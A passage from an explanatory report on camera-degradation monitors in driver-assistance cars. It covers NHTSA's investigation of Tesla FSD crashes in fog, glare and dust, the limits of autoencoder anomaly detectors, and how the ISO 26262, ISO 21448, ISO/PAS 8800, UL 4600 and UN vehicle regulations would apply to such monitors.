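Tesla introduced the degradation detection system when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. Three out of nine is not a detection rate, because the sample includes only crashes and therefore leaves out any that a timely alert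 prevented. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels had kept it from identifying all relevant crashes consistently, so some may be missing.

None of these documents identifies Tesla's system as an autoencoder, so the case shows what any degradation monitor has to achieve but not how well autoencoders perform. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA names two versions of the software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asks how many training images show fog, glare or dust and where the "classification threshold" lies. Those questions would suit a classifier trained on labelled examples better than an autoencoder trained on normal driving. But NHTSA also asks Tesla to describe the algorithm, so the wording is only weak evidence that the system is a classifier.

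### From an obscured view to disengagement

One of the 24 questions in the July 2026 request divides the system's response into four time intervals, which Tesla must report for each type and severity of reduced visibility that makes FSD disengage. The right-hand column shows what would determine each interval if the monitor were an autoencoder.

| Interval requested by NHTSA | What would determine it |
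|---|---|
| Obscured view appears to system recognises it | Anomaly score, threshold and number of frames combined |
| Recognition to decision to stay engaged or disengage | Rule for choosing a fallback |
| First detection to driver alert | Any wait for stronger evidence before warning |
| Alert to disengagement | Time allowed for the driver to take over |

Suppose a dust cloud comes into view 150 metres ahead of a car travelling at 100 km/h. The system recognises the cloud after 2 seconds, alerts the driver half a second later and disengages 3 seconds after that. By then the car has travelled 153 metres, so the driver gets control just inside the cloud.

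The first interval begins when the obscured area comes into view, before it affects the whole frame. An autoencoder that averages its error over the frame might respond only when the car is about to enter the dust cloud. The delays in Cai and Koutsoukos's braking test started from a rain setting in the simulator, so they aren't directly comparable with the interval NHTSA wants.

NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear, and notes that wipers may clear ordinary rain and headlights may deal with darkness. A monitor that raises an alarm on every wet night would therefore flag many conditions outside the alleged defect. Tesla must also identify any reduced-visibility conditions that its system cannot recognise. For an autoencoder, these would have to include fog or darkness that it reconstructs too well to flag.

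NHTSA also asks about the threshold. It wants counts of correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and correctly ignored cases, and the reasons for any change to the threshold. It asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases. NHTSA could use these counts to check whether Tesla made the ride smoother by accepting later or fewer warnings.

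A correct detection is of little use if the driver doesn't notice the alert. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked for the reasons and for any studies of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond. It has also asked for the colour, loudness, duration and position of each alert, and whether a driver can dismiss it.

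### Tesla's reply and the state of the case

Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the individual crashes, the driver alerts and the reduction of false alarms. The answers on time intervals and detection counts were still due in August. As of early December, NHTSA appeared to have published neither Tesla's answers nor a decision to close the case or seek a recall. An engineering analysis typically takes up to 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, so a decision would come by about September 2027.

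The public may never see the most useful answers. Tesla argued in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that its first response would show competitors how FSD works in reduced visibility, and asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts confidential "in perpetuity". Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers data on eight more reported incidents. A response from the summer of 2025 has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

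Tesla has said that it found a way to remove the effect of glare. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the preliminary evaluation, mentions that Tesla described this "direct photon-counting" capability on an earnings call in April 2025. NHTSA has since asked for test results and for the hardware and software versions that have it. If the capability works, the cars would need fewer glare alerts, but it wouldn't help a camera see through dust.

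NHTSA has also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek speculates in *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) that the document shows radar detecting what cameras miss, but acknowledges that its contents are unknown.

### ISO 26262 and the time allowed for a fault

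NHTSA investigates after cars crash, while the safety standards apply during development, and carmakers generally follow them voluntarily. Under ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions such as a frozen camera, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily the driver could prevent it. These ratings determine the required safety level, from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding).

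The standard includes a time limit called the fault tolerant time interval, which runs from the fault to the moment when it could cause a hazardous event if no safety mechanism acted. Detection and reaction have to fit within it:

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{react}}<t_{\text{tolerant}}.$$

In the earlier time budget for a car travelling at 97 km/h, 1.25 seconds passed between capturing an image and building up brake pressure. If a frozen camera could lead to a collision within one second, that monitor would be too slow, even without counting the time the car needs to slow down.

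For hardware, engineers also calculate diagnostic coverage, the share of a component's failures that a safety mechanism detects, weighted by how often each type occurs. The standard treats 99 percent as high coverage. In an invented example, 60 percent of a camera's failures are lost signals, 30 percent are frozen images and 10 percent are colour faults. An autoencoder that catches all the lost signals, none of the frozen images and nine in ten colour faults has 69 percent coverage. Adding a frame counter that catches every frozen image would raise the total to 99 percent, which shows why a simple check can contribute more than a better autoencoder.

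To use a learned monitor as such a safety mechanism, a developer would need to inject each type of fault on the car's own computer and measure the detection rate and the longest detection delay. The developer would also have to show that a crash of the driving software cannot disable the monitor, and that the car detects when the monitor itself has failed. For example, the car could feed the monitor a known faulty image at every start and check that it raises an alarm.

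ISO 26262 was written for conventional software, in which engineers can trace each piece of code to a written requirement. They cannot do this for each of the million or so weights in an autoencoder. Developers can avoid part of the problem by using conventional checks for the faults they can list and claiming only an additional benefit from the autoencoder.

### ISO 21448 and conditions nobody has listed

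The glare crashes fall mainly under ISO 21448, because a camera facing a low sun may be working as designed. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. It divides scenarios into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The aim is to shrink the known and unknown hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable.

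For known conditions, the evidence comes from planned tests. A developer would drive through fog of several densities, record when perception begins to miss objects, and check that the monitor raises an alarm early enough. Unnecessary braking is also a hazard, so the tests need to include harmless scenes that look unusual, to check for false alarms.

For the unknown group, a developer can train an autoencoder without a list of hazards but can't test its response to a condition nobody has thought of. The remaining option is to drive for a long time in varied conditions and count the misses. If misses are independent and none occurs in $T$ hours, the true rate is below about $3/T$ per hour with 95 percent confidence. Showing fewer than one dangerous miss per 100,000 hours would therefore take about 300,000 hours of driving without one, in the same mix of conditions as real use.

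The developer also needs a way to notice each miss. A monitor that fails to detect fog leaves no record of it, so someone has to compare the recordings with another sensor, a weather report or a human label. Developers can't take this for granted, since Tesla has had difficulty consistently identifying even crashes. The standard also calls for developers to keep watching for new hazards after the cars go on sale. Recordings saved when an autoencoder raises an alarm could help, since each one may move a condition from the unknown group to the known one.

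### ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 and the case for a learned monitor

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for machine learning in road vehicles to the two older standards. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It treats data as part of the safety evidence, so developers have to specify what a data set must contain, check that it does, and track changes to the data and the model.

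For an autoencoder, this means documenting how the developer chose normal drives, separated training drives from test drives, and tested each retrained version. NHTSA requested much the same evidence from Tesla when it asked about the size of each data set, the number of fog and glare examples, and the dates of any changes, although its letter does not cite the specification.

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it suits a robotaxi better than it suits Tesla's supervised system. The developer has to write a safety case, like the one for SMIRK, and have independent assessors examine it. The standard doesn't prescribe a type of monitor or a minimum detection rate. But a developer who claims in the safety case that the car stops safely when its cameras degrade has to support every step, from the detection rate to the choice of stopping place.

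The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds on the road. For a degradation monitor, one indicator might be how many times per 1,000 hours lidar detects an obstacle that the cameras missed while the monitor raised no alarm. If that number exceeds its limit, the developer has to revise the safety case or the car. A count of alarms would be a poor indicator because it falls both when the weather improves and when the monitor stops working.

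### UN rules on detection range and handover

UN vehicle regulations are binding in the countries that apply them, which include Japan and the members of the European Union but not the United States. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways, where the driver may look away but must take over when asked. The system must check itself for failures and detect environmental conditions that shorten its sensors' detection range. It must also compensate for those conditions, for example by slowing down or handing control back to the driver.

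This is a problem for an autoencoder because its error does not measure distance. An error of 0.06 might correspond to 200 metres of visibility on one road and 60 on another. A developer would have to measure the detection range and the anomaly score together in fog, spray and glare, and show that the alarm comes before the range becomes too short for the car's speed. In its request, NHTSA also asks for maximum detection distances in fog, smoke and glare.

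If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre, usually slowing to a stop. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car covers 361 metres in that time. The system must therefore keep driving safely with degraded sensors, or detect the problem well before it becomes critical.

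UN Regulation 171 applies to assistance systems that a driver supervises, so it is the closest match to FSD. The system must warn the driver when it detects that it has reached one of its limits, and must monitor whether the driver is paying attention. Evidence for a learned monitor would need to include tests with drivers as well as recordings, since the warning works only if the driver responds in time. A UN regulation drafted for automated driving systems in general combines a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and reports from cars in use.

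### Whether any production car uses an autoencoder

No carmaker or robotaxi operator appears to have publicly documented using an autoencoder in a production safety monitor. The closest examples are the research projects described earlier, such as the Mercedes-Benz and Ford tests on vehicle signals. The safety layer that Waymo has described checks planned paths instead.

The lack of public examples is only weak evidence that nobody uses an autoencoder, because companies rarely publish the design of their monitors. Tesla has asked for confidentiality even when answering a regulator. Without public examples, outsiders have no detection rate, false-alarm rate or detection delay for an autoencoder in cars that the public can buy or ride in.
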